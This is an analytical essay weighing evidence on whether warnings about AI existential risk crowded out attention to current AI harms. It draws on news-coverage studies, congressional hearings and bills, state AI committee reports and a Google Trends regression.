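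Comparing these figures with the later ones gives only weak evidence that attention to bias fell as existential risk became prominent. Bias appeared in 25 per cent of the articles in 2021–22, and discrimination in 13 per cent of those in the 27-country study, but the difference between the samples could easily account for the whole gap. The 2021–22 figure covers articles in three elite American newspapers with AI as their central topic, while the 27-country study covers 157 outlets and any article that matched a search term and reported harm. Even if the share did halve, the number of articles about bias may have risen, because AI coverage as a whole grew so much.

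Older trends complicate the baseline further. Nguyen, who co-wrote the American newspaper study, had earlier counted explicit references to risks from data and AI between 2010 and 2022. Bruinsma and colleagues report that he found such references in 47 per cent of articles centred on AI, but that they were already declining by 2020 and 2021. Warnings issued in 2023 could not have caused a decline that began earlier. Loss of control was not a new theme either. *Method, Mind, and Morality* reports that Fast and Horvitz's 2017 analysis of 30 years of New York Times coverage had already documented growing concern about it.

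### After ChatGPT

Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024) made the most useful comparison over time in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*. They collected 5,846 articles published in equal periods before and after ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022, from 18 of the most visited free English-language news sites, including the BBC, Fox News and the Times of India. The monthly average rose from 132 articles to 842, a little over sixfold, although they call the increase tenfold in their abstract. They found the articles through Google, which may favour recent pages, so the true increase could be smaller.

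To measure danger, they used software that recognises types of situation from the words in a sentence. The verb "warn", for example, signals a warning. They counted situations involving risk, crime, weapons or deception in sentences that mentioned AI. The share of articles with at least one such situation rose from 37.7 to 44.8 per cent. Because the total number of articles also grew, the number with at least one rose from about 50 a month to about 380.

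Part of the rise in share may come from the method. The average article mentioned AI about nine times before the release and twelve times after it, so the software had more sentences in which to find a danger. But danger also rose from 1.76 to 2.19 per cent of all the situations the software identified, which longer discussions of AI would not cause by themselves.

Ryazanov and colleagues then read 200 danger-related sentences from each half of the period. Before ChatGPT, their two coders judged AI to be the source of the danger in 35 and 31 per cent of the sentences. Afterwards the figures were 64 and 67.5 per cent. The share of sentences about vague or unspecified threats roughly doubled, to 28 and 30.5 per cent. Specific dangers accounted for about half of the increase or more, and the researchers point to AI-assisted fraud and abuse in particular. The vague threats are harder to interpret,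 because a sentence about "the dangers of AI" might refer to extinction, job loss or nothing in particular.

This study can show change over time, and it counts against a simple version of the distraction hypothesis in which talk of catastrophe pushed current harms out of the news. It cannot separate the effect of the warnings from the effect of ChatGPT. Its "after" period begins with ChatGPT's release, almost four months before the call for a pause, so it includes winter stories about students cheating as well as the warnings that came in spring. The data also end on 31 May 2023, one day after the extinction statement, so they miss most of the coverage that the statement received.

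Roe and Perkins (2023), in *What they're not telling you about ChatGPT*, analysed 671 British headlines about ChatGPT and AI from January to May 2023. Vicsek and colleagues cite their work among the studies suggesting that the news was emphasising risks more than before. But the sample contains no headlines from before ChatGPT's release, so it cannot show that change by itself. Allaham and colleagues note that Roe and Perkins found no strong political polarisation, whereas an earlier British study found that left-leaning outlets emphasised discrimination and privacy and right-leaning ones emphasised economics and national security.

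### Swedish opinion pages

The Swedish study is small, but it separates the two concerns and follows both over time. Bruinsma and colleagues divided the 74 opinion articles, published up to October 2023, among three coders. An article received a risk label only if risk was part of its core argument. They classed 31 articles as about concrete, short-term risks, 11 as about hypothetical or existential risks, and 32 as not mainly about risk.

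Articles about existential risk and articles about current harms both became more frequent from January 2023, and those about current harms increased more. Both increased even though an opinion page has limited space each day and the two topics could plausibly compete for it.

Two articles in the newspaper Göteborgs-Posten suggest how warnings about existential risk might even draw attention to current harms. On 18 February 2023 the paper published an article accusing the leading AI companies of playing Russian roulette. Six days later it published another, titled (in translation) "Scaremongering about AI hides the real problems". The second article appears to be a reply to the first. If so, a warning about extinction gave critics an opening to write about current harms. The second article is also an early statement of the distraction hypothesis. Moa Johansson co-wrote both that article and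 the study, and she disclosed this and left the coding of the article to her colleagues.

With so few articles, individual writers make a large difference. A single mathematician wrote four of the 11 articles on long-term risk, while no computer scientists, politicians or non-profit representatives wrote any. Sweden may also be unusual, since Bruinsma and colleagues thought long-term risk was less prominent there than among AI developers and computer scientists in the United States.

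### Prominence and tone

None of the studies above weights its articles by readership or position, so critics of the focus on extinction can fairly object that the counts give a front-page warning the same weight as a short item in the technology section. For example, a newspaper might publish ten articles about AI's dangers in a week, with one about extinction leading the front page and reaching a million readers while the other nine reach 50,000 each. The extinction article would then account for 10 per cent of the articles but almost 70 per cent of the reads.

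Article counts can miss tone, which could leave a reader thinking mainly of catastrophe even if most articles were about fraud. The Reuters Institute complains of "plenty of sensationalist coverage" of killer robots and possible future existential risk, but also praises reporters who help people understand AI. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* reports that all three newspapers studied commonly compared AI to nuclear weapons or the effects of climate change. Ryazanov and colleagues found that warnings tripled as a share of the situations their software identified, a much steeper rise than for danger as a whole.

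Researchers have begun to measure the tone of coverage. *An Alien in the Newsroom* (2024) builds an index of "AI anxiety" from European and American headlines, combining several indicators of whether a headline presents AI as autonomous, opaque and independent of people. Such an index could detect alarm that a count of topics would miss, but it would not show which danger caused the alarm, since a headline about a secretive welfare algorithm could also score highly. Other current harms, such as deepfake abuse and chatbots that encourage suicide, make frightening headlines too.

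Experiments are needed to measure how much alarming headlines affect readers. The prominence of extinction stories matters to the distraction hypothesis if they displace lead stories about current harms. Testing for this displacement would require records of front pages and broadcast running orders, as in Zhu's work on the public agenda, with stories about extinction and current harms coded separately.

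Prominence also depends on whom journalists quote. Ryazanov and colleagues found that news articles quoted and mentioned business and political leaders more often after ChatGPT's release. If those leaders displaced civil-rights advocates, concerns about current harms might have lost influence even if the number of articles about them did not fall. But activists were already rare as sources. They appeared in eight of the 208 American newspaper articles from 2021–22, although former employees of technology companies, including Gebru, appeared in 32. Seven of the eight articles with activists stressed AI's costs over its benefits.

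Zai, Rohrbach and Hänggli Fricker studied which people and organisations had a voice in AI news in Switzerland, Germany, Britain and the United States from November 2020 to November 2022. ChatGPT appeared just as that period ended, so repeating the study on later articles would show whether advocates focused on current harms became less prominent.

### The second surge

None of these studies covers the second surge, which began in July 2026, so they cannot show whether coverage of chatbots and children, jobs, deepfakes or data centres fell, held steady or rose in the following months. The most recent data come from *Perceptions of AI* (2026), a report by the media-analysis company CARMA on 6,006 articles from 500 outlets in 45 markets. It covers January to June 2026, ending just before the break-in at Hugging Face, and could serve as a baseline for the surge. Its special topics include military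 uses of AI, a backlash among young people and the influence of chief executives.

The old categories would not suit the new events well. The break-in concerns both current harms and existential risk, so a coder who had to choose one label could make coverage of current harms appear to rise or fall. Environmental harm was the smallest category in the 27-country study, at under 2 per cent, so growth in coverage of data centres' electricity and water use could look large in percentage terms while involving few articles.

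A useful count would follow the same outlets from early 2026, allow several labels for each article, and report weekly volumes and shares. It would also need a way to estimate what editors would have published without the news about extinction. Court rulings and official reports could help, because their dates seldom depend on that news. If rulings in similar deepfake cases received shorter or less prominent coverage in weeks when an extinction warning led the news than in quieter weeks, that would be evidence of crowding-out, even if the total number of deepfake stories had risen.

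## Attention in Congress and other parts of government

Members of Congress kept introducing bills on deepfakes, fraud, elections and jobs after existential risk entered their debates in 2023. The evidence for crowding-out is stronger where a few people control the agenda, as in the British government's 2023 summit and the Senate's talks on an AI safety bill in September 2026. Nobody appears to have published a count of federal bills or hearings by subject that covers the years before and after the first surge in attention to existential risk, so both sides are arguing from incomplete lists.

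### Five measures and a baseline

A legislature's attention to a subject can mean mentions in the record, hearings, witnesses, bills introduced or laws enacted. These take up different amounts of legislative time. A member can mention extinction in one sentence or introduce a bill that has no chance of passing. A hearing takes up an afternoon that a committee cannot use for anything else, and time for floor votes is scarcer still. Crowding-out is therefore most likely to affect hearings and laws, but researchers have mostly counted mentions and bills.

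The AI Index (2021), an annual report from Stanford University, provides a baseline. For the Congress that sat from January 2019 to January 2021, it counts 173 pieces of legislation that focused on AI or mentioned it, 70 committee reports, and 243 reports that the Congressional Research Service wrote for members. The total of 486 was more than three times that of the previous Congress, but half of the documents were these research reports. A long bill with one clause on AI also counts as much as a bill entirely about facial recognition.

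The same report includes a count of mentions of AI in the Congressional Record, the official account of proceedings. The consultancy McKinsey searched the Record for "artificial intelligence" and "machine learning" but not for "AI". It counted each event once, however often members used a term. The same search today would miss speakers who say only "AI".

Neither count sorts its results by subject. The closest thing to an earlier breakdown by subject is the AI Index's review of policy papers that 42 think tanks, civil-society groups and companies published in 2019 and 2020. Most of the papers were about innovation, international security or the regulation of industry. Ethics, equity, privacy and justice appeared largely as secondary topics. So current harms were already a minor topic in Washington's policy papers more than two years before the extinction statement.

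Hearings should be easier to classify. *CoCoHD* (Hiray, Liu and colleagues, 2024) compiles records of 32,697 congressional hearings from January 1997 to January 2024, including dates, committees and witnesses. The researchers tested the dataset on fossil fuels, and nobody seems to have used it for AI. One obstacle is that transcripts can take months or years to appear. For the House Energy and Commerce Committee, the researchers found none for 2021 and 2022 and only a few for 2023, the most important years for a comparison.

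### Bills and forums in 2023

In the six months after the extinction statement, members of both parties introduced bills on liability for AI-generated content, privacy, workers' rights, the labelling of AI content, election interference, deepfakes and transparency. None became law before that Congress ended in January 2025. Members had therefore not stopped proposing remedies for current harms, but this is weak evidence on whether attention to existential risk made those remedies less likely to pass.

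The Algorithmic Accountability Act would require companies to assess the effects of automated systems that make important decisions about people. Its sponsors introduced it in 2019, 2022, 2023 and 2025. The first two attempts failed when hardly anyone in Congress was talking about extinction. Attention to existential risk is therefore not needed to explain why the bill failed again in 2023, though competition for attention could have reduced its chances further.

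The Senate's main effort that year was a series of nine closed-door AI Insight Forums, which Majority Leader Chuck Schumer held between September and December. Five were mostly about current harms or closely related matters: the workforce; uses of AI in sensitive areas such as health and finance; elections; privacy and liability; and transparency and copyright. One was about long-term risk and "doomsday scenarios". The other three were a general opening session, a meeting on innovation and a meeting on national security.

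Judging by their titles, one of the nine forums was about existential risk. Titles are a rough guide, because guests at the opening session could talk about anything and the public could not watch. Even so, the agenda included present harms, which is hard to reconcile with Nature's claim that June that talk of extinction was hindering their regulation. Such talk could still have hindered regulation in the Senate in other ways.

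### Two agendas in one week

On 30 October 2023, President Biden signed a long executive order on AI. Two days later, the British government opened its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The critics have a much stronger case about the summit than about the order.

Three of the summit's four roundtables on risk covered subjects tied to existential risk: dangerous misuse, sudden leaps in capability and loss of control. The fourth had to cover democracy, human rights, civil rights, fairness and equality. More than 100 civil-society organisations, trade unions and individuals signed an open letter that called the summit a "missed opportunity" and said it had marginalised the workers and communities most affected by AI.

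Only four sessions covered risk, so the one on loss of control took a slot that could have gone to discrimination. The organisers said beforehand that they did not mean to play down bias, misinformation or job losses, which they thought were better dealt with in existing international talks and each country's own lawmaking.

This division of work is reasonable if the other places are dealing with those harms. The European Union was then negotiating the final details of its AI Act. Britain was a weaker example, because its government had decided in March 2023 to leave AI to existing regulators rather than legislate. A British campaigner against biased algorithms could reasonably doubt that the problem was being dealt with elsewhere.

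Biden's order covered bias, fraud, deception, privacy and job losses, and required the developers of the most powerful models to report the results of safety tests. Joy Buolamwini complained that same month that talk of hypothetical harms was shifting legislative attention, but she welcomed the order as comprehensive. Some people who work on current harms criticized how the order handled them, objecting that it said too little about data or would be hard to enforce.

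But the order is a weak test of crowding-out, because an executive order has no length limit and drafters can add a requirement for powerful models without removing anything about hiring software. The length of a provision also doesn't show how binding it is. The reporting requirement bound companies directly, whereas many of the civil-rights provisions directed agencies to write guidance. Later White House rules did bind agencies when they used AI in decisions affecting people's rights.

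### Fellows in congressional offices

In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, the largest funder of work on existential risk, was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in key congressional offices, federal agencies and influential think tanks in Washington. The article, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, said the wider network was pressing policymakers to put the risk of an AI apocalypse first, "potentially boxing out other worries". Lazzaro (2023), summarising the report in Fortune, described the influence as covert.

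The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit, placed the fellows. According to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, called the arrangement a conflict of interest because the fellows might help write laws that mattered to their funders. Horizon replied that the fellowship did not aim to pursue particular policies and did not screen applicants for their views.

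This is the most specific mechanism anyone has proposed for crowding-out in Congress. Few legislators have an AI specialist on their staff, so one knowledgeable adviser can influence which experts the office calls and which bills it takes up. A dozen people in the right offices could have considerable influence. Horizon's reply does not fully answer the objection, because an organisation can choose fellows without asking about their opinions and still attract mostly people who share its funders' concerns.

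However, Politico qualified its claim with the word "potentially." An externally funded fellow adds to an office's capacity. If the office would otherwise have had nobody working on AI, the fellow might have helped it with deepfakes as well as with dangerous models. The reporting includes no example of an office dropping a bill on current harms, or failing to invite a witness, because of a fellow.

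Researchers could compare offices that took a fellow with similar offices that did not, using the AI bills their members sponsored before and after. The comparison would be imperfect, because members who already worried about catastrophe may have been more eager to accept a fellow. But it would be a better test than inferring the donors' intentions from their other grants.

### A new administration

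Federal policy gave current harms much less attention in 2025 than in 2023, mainly because the president changed. Donald Trump revoked Biden's AI order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) describes how his administration treated Biden's AI policies as barriers to innovation and issued a new order to remove regulatory obstacles.

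The revocation ended both the reporting requirement for powerful models and the provisions on civil rights. If existential risk had been taking over the federal agenda, the order's provisions on it should have survived. Some later changes specifically targeted work on current harms. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the administration recommended removing references to misinformation and to diversity, equity and inclusion from the government's standard AI risk management guide. This fits the administration's wider hostility to such work, which also led to researchers losing federal grants.

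Similar bills had failed repeatedly before 2023. This casts doubt on the argument that Congress left these protections easy to revoke because it spent 2023 listening to warnings of extinction instead of writing the protections into law. Ruling it out entirely would require a record of how committees spent their time.

The administration also backed a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI, which would have blocked state laws on both biased hiring tools and catastrophic risk. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* reported that industry groups were lobbying for the moratorium in June 2025, and that one group funded by Meta had planned to spend at least a million dollars on advertising. Republican senators including Josh Hawley and Marsha Blackburn asked their leader to drop it. A few days later, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

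The idea came back that September. Akin Gump's *AI Hearings* (2025) reports that one witness at a House Judiciary hearing proposed that Congress could override all state AI rules for a time, or only certain kinds, such as those on frontier models and on algorithmic bias. Supporters of frontier-model rules and supporters of bias rules face the same opponents here. If those opponents won, any later count of laws would appear to show a loss for current harms.

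### One law and several hearings in 2025

In 2025, Congress passed a law on a current AI harm, the TAKE IT DOWN Act. The act, signed on 19 May, makes it a crime to publish sexual images of people without their consent, including AI-generated images, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a request. It is the only enacted measure in the law firm Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026), which lists selected bills and was last updated in January 2026.

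The tracker's sections on consumers and civil liberties, developers, and employment contain 36 measures, including that Act. Sorted by main subject, they look like this:

| Main subject | Bills | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Current harms | 21 | Deepfakes, scams, discrimination, chatbots used by children, layoffs |
| China, exports and foreign AI | 8 | Chip sales, investment, AI that federal contractors may use |
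| Other | 7 | Training for small businesses, Medicare payments, protection for whistleblowers |
| Existential risk | 0 | |

Some of the borderline cases could be classified differently, but not enough to change the overall result. The larger problem is that Steptoe warns it chose the bills to reflect particular topics, so the count of zero does not show that no such bill existed. In June 2025 Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi said he was working on one, the "AGI Safety Act", which would require artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most tasks) to be aligned with human values.

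He said so at the hearing that led Transformer to write that Washington was waking up. Representative Jill Tokuda, responding to a witness, called artificial superintelligence "one of the largest existential threats that we face right now" and asked what would happen if a state lost control of its own system. Representative Dusty Johnson thought the testimony had frightened many of his colleagues. Others asked about AI systems that do AI research and about a treaty on the most extreme military uses.

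The House select committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party held the hearing. Its members had met to discuss how to beat China, so if they had not talked about superintelligence, they would probably have talked more about chips or espionage. The discussion drew attention to existential risk, but it is hard to see how it took any away from algorithmic bias. In a consumer-protection committee, the same discussion could have taken time that members would otherwise have spent on bias.

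Akin Gump, a law firm that follows Congress, listed four AI hearings in one week that September. Besides the hearing on state laws, one was about harm from chatbots, one about the state of AI and the economy, and one about AI in finance. None was about existential risk. At the chatbot hearing, Senator Richard Blumenthal called for safeguards for children and tests before release, and Hawley wanted victims to be able to sue. One week is a tiny sample and may have been unusual, but it shows that committees were still examining current harms three months after the June hearing.

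### From the April roundtable to the safety bill

By 2026, members of Congress often raised both existential risk and current harms in the same session. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* describes a roundtable that a House Oversight subcommittee held on 16 April.

According to that 2026 article, Representative William Timmons asked whether using someone's likeness in AI pornography should be illegal, and James Walkinshaw worried about federal workers giving sensitive data to chatbots. Yassamin Ansari raised energy use and the climate. Eli Crane asked whether anyone present believed that "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction".

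Robert Atkinson, who founded a technology think tank, did not think AI would kill anyone in the room, but he urged the government to fund safety research. Crane's question did not stop Timmons from asking his, but it probably got more attention in headlines, since the article's headline mentions fears of "destruction" and not pornography.

On 10 August, 19 House Democrats responded to the July break-in at Hugging Face by asking the Speaker to schedule public hearings with the heads of the largest AI companies (Casar, Ramirez and colleagues, 2026). Their letter begins with the hacking incidents, warns of a much larger catastrophe, and then discusses the millions of workers whom AI might displace.

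So the letter uses alarm about runaway systems to draw attention to a current harm as well, as we would expect if the two concerns were complementary. But job loss is the only current harm it discusses in any detail. It doesn't mention discrimination, deepfakes or surveillance, although several signatories have long records on civil rights. Warnings of catastrophe may draw attention to some current harms but not others, and a single total for "current harms" would hide this difference.

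In September the warnings began to affect legislation directly. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) relays a report that Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were negotiating an AI safety bill, largely because Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic. People familiar with the talks called the bill the only realistic chance of passing AI safety legislation before the November elections.

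Congress is a good place to look for crowding-out because few members lead on AI, and the same ones lead on both existential risk and current harms. Among the senators involved, Cruz sponsored the TAKE IT DOWN Act in the Senate. Klobuchar has sponsored bills on AI scams, price-fixing algorithms and preparing election officials for AI. Hawley, who wrote to OpenAI in September about an investigation into the Hugging Face attack, has sponsored bills on chatbots and on reporting AI-related layoffs.

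Whether the safety bill sets back action on current harms depends on what it contains and what would have passed without it. Klobuchar promised "commonsense guardrails to address the risks posed by AI systems", which could include more than loss of control. If the negotiators add protections against fraud or deepfakes, an extinction warning will have given those protections a better chance of passing than they had on their own. If the bill covers only catastrophic risk and Congress does nothing else on AI for a year, critics will have their strongest example so far of existential risk crowding out current harms.

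Invitations to speak are easier to judge. Senator Bernie Sanders planned a closed briefing for colleagues on the "extraordinary dangers" of AI. The reported speakers were Geoffrey Hinton, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, and Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who had helped investigate the break-in. None is known mainly for work on current harms. Sanders could have invited someone who is, but without the summer's events he might not have held a briefing at all.

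Congress may also add hearing time for AI. LaCasse says House Democrats were considering a select committee on AI, with the power to compel evidence, if they won the House. Some Democrats on committees that already oversee AI were expected to resist. If those committees had to give up their AI work to the new one, total hearing time might hardly grow, and the new committee's chair would have a large say in which dangers got a hearing.

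### The "visibility gap" and two counts of documents

Domínguez Hernández and colleagues argue in *Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models* (2024) that AI governance has a "visibility gap". They say research has documented a wide range of harms to people, society and the environment, while some of the most influential international initiatives concentrate on abstract and mainly hypothetical issues. They don't want speculative concerns about existential threats to hide the documented harms.

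The Bletchley agenda fits this description well. But the gap has two weaknesses as evidence for crowding-out. Governments may also have neglected the research on harms before 2023, in which case attention to existential risk did not create the gap. And Domínguez Hernández and colleagues discuss influential initiatives, which may not resemble governments' other output. Freire and colleagues think experiments on individuals count against a simple version of the distraction hypothesis, but they treat the effect on institutions' agendas as an open question.

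*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) examined 684 federal documents from January 2020 to 20 January 2026, including bills, laws, executive orders and agency papers. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored each document's coverage of 24 risks. A passing reference of a few sentences counted as minimal coverage, and good coverage required specific measures against the risk.

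Migineishvili and colleagues read reports by state AI committees, which governors and legislatures set up to advise them. They ran up to 64 Google searches for each state and found committees in 31 states, of which 18 had published a report. They then recorded every risk that a report mentioned, however briefly. Both studies use the risk categories of the MIT AI Risk Repository:

| Risk | Federal documents (of 684) | State reports (of 18) |
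|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 27% | 44% |
| Fraud and scams | 23% (or 16%) | 44% |
| Disinformation and surveillance | 19% | 50% |
| Unfair discrimination | 13% | 61% |
| Environmental harm | 6% | 16% |
| Inequality and worse jobs | 5% | 44% |
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 18% | 11% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 16% (or 23%) | 16% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 6% | 0% |

The table gives alternative federal figures because Hung and colleagues appear to have mixed up two categories. Their appendix defines fraud under the heading for weapons and weapons under the heading for fraud, so it is unclear which count belongs to which category. The two columns are also not strictly comparable, since the state figures include any mention and the federal ones come from a model's scoring.

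The federal figures give some support to both sides. Discrimination appears in 87 documents and AI pursuing its own goals in only 38. Documents that mention discrimination are also more likely to propose something definite about it, with 43 per cent reaching good coverage, compared with 26 per cent of those that mention AI pursuing its own goals. But dangerous capabilities appear in 123 documents, more than discrimination does. That category includes deception, help with weapons and hacking, and much of the interest in it may come from ordinary national-security concerns, since more than 400 of the documents refer to national security.

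The federal study cannot show change over time because it pools six years, which include two surges of legislation and three presidencies. It also gives a failed bill the same weight as a major executive order.

The documents are dated, so Hung and colleagues, or anyone else with the archive, could split the counts by year. The most useful finding for the critics would be a fall in documents on discrimination between 2022 and 2024, before the change of president.

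The state figures are harder for the critics to explain, because the state reports give more attention to current harms than to existential risk. Eleven of the 18 reports discuss discrimination, and none discusses AI pursuing its own goals. In the research literature that Migineishvili and colleagues used for comparison, 48 per cent of sources mention that risk. Vermont's committee reported in 2020, but all the others did so in 2023 or later, when warnings of extinction were familiar to anyone following AI.

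A few of the reports mention related dangers, such as AI-assisted weapons, so existential risk is not wholly absent. State committees also have practical reasons to leave it out, because states have more say over schools, hiring and benefits than over the race to build superintelligence. The finding shows that a large group of American policymakers gave loss of control no space that could have gone to discrimination, during either the first surge or its aftermath, but it does not extend to Congress or to international summits.

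Seven of the 18 reports do not mention discrimination and evidently cover other subjects instead. Migineishvili and colleagues scored how fully each report covered the benefits and risks of AI in nine areas. For government services, benefits scored 30 out of 36 points and risks scored 21. For agriculture, no report mentioned any risks.

The committees' choice of advisers supports the same conclusion. New Jersey's committee promised to give priority to underserved communities, but only three of the 35 outsiders it consulted came from civic groups. Nineteen came from industry, including Microsoft and several start-ups, and 11 came from universities.

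## Search interest and followers of advocates

After the first surge of attention to existential risk in 2023, Google searches rose for most of the people and organisations known for work on current harms, and several of them gained Twitter followers faster. This is good evidence that their visibility did not collapse, but much weaker evidence about the effect of the surge itself. Only Grunewald appears to have tried to estimate that effect on searches, and most of his estimates are too uncertain to show an effect in either direction.

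### What a search index measures

Google Trends measures a term's share of all searches. According to Google, it takes a sample of searches, divides those for the term by all searches in the same place and period, and scales the result from 0 to 100. The index can therefore fall even when searches for a term increase, as it would if searches for "algorithmic bias" grew by 10 per cent while all searches grew by 20 per cent.

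Search interest also doesn't show why people look someone up. Someone might search for Timnit Gebru because they admire her work, were annoyed by an interview or need a citation for an essay. Google warns that its index is not a poll, and that a spike means only that many people seem to be searching for a subject "for some unspecified reason".

The index is least reliable for rarely searched terms. Google shows very low volumes as zero and adds small random fluctuations to protect privacy, so the graph for an obscure name may be mostly noise. Each day's download also uses a new sample of searches. Medeiros and Pires (2021), in *The Proper Use of Google Trends in Forecasting Models*, compared three downloads of the same ten years of Brazilian searches for "GDP growth". Two had a correlation of only 0.496, where 1 is a perfect match. Averaging seven downloads at a time raised the correlation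 to 0.92. Deborah Raji and the Ada Lovelace Institute are probably searched for less often than GDP growth, and Grunewald's post does not mention averaging.

Google Flu Trends, which tried to forecast influenza from searches, became less and less accurate. *GoogleTrendArchive* (2026) concludes from this that search data should supplement other measurements, not replace them.

### Grunewald's analysis step by step

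Grunewald chose 14 search topics: four subjects, five advocates and five organisations. He also measured searches for existential risk and for AI in general. His data start on 1 January 2022, just under two years before he published. He does not say whether the readings were daily or weekly. But Google Trends supplies weekly figures for any period between nine months and five years, according to *Forecasting Cryptocurrencies Log-Returns* (2022), so he probably had about 100 weekly readings for each topic. To get daily figures, he would have had to combine several shorter downloads.

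He then standardised each series by measuring it in standard deviations. A standard deviation is roughly the typical distance between a reading and the average. If a topic's index averages 40 and is usually within about 10 points of that, a week at 50 is one standard deviation above average. Standardising puts every topic on the same scale but doesn't show how many searches each one gets. One standard deviation could be a few hundred searches for Raji and far more for "copyright".

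The third step was a causal model. Grunewald assumed that general interest in AI affects both interest in existential risk and interest in each of the 14 topics, and that interest in existential risk may affect the topics as well. In its simplest form, such a model can be written

y = a + bx + cg + e

where y is interest in a topic such as Joy Buolamwini, x is interest in existential risk, g is general interest in AI, and e is everything else. The number of interest is b, the change in y when x rises by one standard deviation and g stays the same. For b to be a causal effect, the other influences on existential risk must be unrelated to the other influences on the topic. Grunewald states this assumption openly, and also says that the model is "of course" not accurate.

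The table gives his estimates of b with 95 per cent intervals. The last column compares average interest after the surge with the average between ChatGPT's release and the surge.

| Search topic | Estimated effect of existential risk | 95% interval | Change after the surge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic bias | +0.2 | −0.03 to 0.39 | +0.5 |
| AI ethics | −0.1 | −0.24 to −0.02 | +1.0 |
| Copyright | −0.3 | −0.44 to −0.10 | +1.3 |
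| Lethal autonomous weapons | +0.1 | −0.16 to 0.30 | −0.5 |
| Emily Bender | +0.4 | 0.20 to 0.59 | −0.1 |
| Joy Buolamwini | −0.1 | −0.24 to 0.13 | +0.3 |
| Timnit Gebru | +0.2 | −0.04 to 0.37 | +0.1 |
| Deborah Raji | −0.1 | −0.38 to 0.10 | +0.3 |
| Meredith Whittaker | +0.1 | −0.06 to 0.35 | +0.6 |
| Ada Lovelace Institute | −0.1 | −0.36 to 0.13 | +0.3 |
| AI Now Institute | 0.0 | −0.13 to 0.29 | +0.9 |
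| Alan Turing Institute | 0.0 | −0.26 to 0.17 | −0.2 |
| Algorithmic Justice League | +0.3 | 0.06 to 0.49 | +0.3 |
| Partnership on AI | −0.1 | −0.30 to 0.03 | +1.0 |

Six of the estimated effects are positive, six are negative and two are zero. Four of the intervals exclude zero, with positive effects for Bender and the Algorithmic Justice League and negative effects for copyright and "AI ethics". In his text, Grunewald names only copyright as a possible exception to his finding that interest in existential risk did not reduce interest in current harms. The omission of "AI ethics" matters because it is the usual name for the whole field, although the estimated effect is small.

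Search interest rose in 11 of the 14 cases and fell for Bender, the Alan Turing Institute and lethal autonomous weapons. Grunewald writes that interest in all four subjects, including autonomous weapons, had been increasing since the spring. But his table shows that interest in autonomous weapons was half a standard deviation lower after the surge than before it. Both could be true if interest dropped in the spring and then partly recovered.

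Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, reads Grunewald's evidence as pointing "quite clearly" to a substantial net rise in attention and resources for AI ethics during the rest of 2023. But he thinks there are too many other possible causes to draw a strong conclusion about what attention to existential risk contributed. Häggström, a mathematician, places himself mostly on the AI safety side, so he had no obvious reason to play the result down.

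### Rising interest and negative effects

Copyright has both the largest rise in the table and the most negative estimated effect. These are compatible because, under the model, interest in copyright rose for other reasons and would have risen further without the interest in existential risk. Crowding-out hidden by a common cause would produce this pattern.

Grunewald acknowledges that the rises alone are inconclusive. He offers three possible explanations: interest in existential risk has no effect on interest in these topics, it had faded by the time of the later readings, or it reduced interest in these topics but something else increased that interest by more.

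Copyright is a poor test case, though, because people search for the word in connection with music videos, school projects and trademark disputes. Grunewald says in a footnote that the variable is "fairly uninformative" for this reason. If so, it should not count as evidence for either side, but he discounts the negative estimate and still includes copyright among the subjects whose growing popularity contradicts the distraction hypothesis.

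He describes effects of about 0.3 standard deviations as relatively weak, since they would move a topic only from the 50th to the 62nd percentile of its own weekly readings. But these are the effects of a one-standard-deviation rise in interest in existential risk, and the surge in early June 2023 was probably much larger at its peak. If it reached three standard deviations, which would be unremarkable for a sharp spike, the estimates imply a fall of 0.9 for copyright, from the 50th percentile to about the 18th, and a rise of 1.2 for Bender. The influence could therefore have been considerable at that time, even if it was faint in an ordinary week.

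### How far the model can be trusted

As a check, Grunewald ran the model on people known for work on existential risk, whose visibility should have risen. It gave +0.3 for Stuart Russell, +0.2 for Max Tegmark, +0.1 each for Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, and −0.1 for Paul Christiano, who is less well known. He found this reassuring, but the figures seem worryingly small. Yudkowsky's article in Time magazine was part of the surge, yet the estimate for him is a quarter of the one for Bender, who disputes the danger. If the method barely detects such an obvious connection, it could easily miss a moderate loss for the Ada Lovelace Institute.

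Noise in the data may be part of the reason. Random fluctuations make a topic's standard deviation larger, so the same real effect is smaller when measured in standard deviations. Noise in the searches for existential risk would also tend to shrink the estimates. Some intervals are also too wide to rule out much. Those for Raji and the Ada Lovelace Institute extend to nearly −0.4, a larger loss than the one estimated for copyright.

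Unmeasured common causes could push the estimates up. In May 2023, for example, a newspaper feature on Hinton's resignation might also have quoted Bender. Readers would have searched for both existential risk and Bender, and this would appear in the estimates as existential risk raising interest in Bender. The number of searches for AI also measures general interest in AI imperfectly, so some of ChatGPT's influence could remain in the estimates after the adjustment.

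Adjusting for general interest in AI could also push the estimates down, because it hides any attention that current harms gained from warnings that drew people to AI as a whole. That is probably the most likely way for the warnings to have helped. It's hard to say which of the two errors is larger.

The number of comparisons is another difficulty. If existential risk had no effect on any of the 14 topics and the tests were independent, there would be an even chance that at least one interval would exclude zero, but the chance of four doing so would be less than one in 200. These odds assume the intervals are wide enough, and they may be too narrow. Search interest in one week usually resembles interest in the week before, so 100 weekly readings contain less information than 100 unrelated ones, and the post mentions no correction for this.

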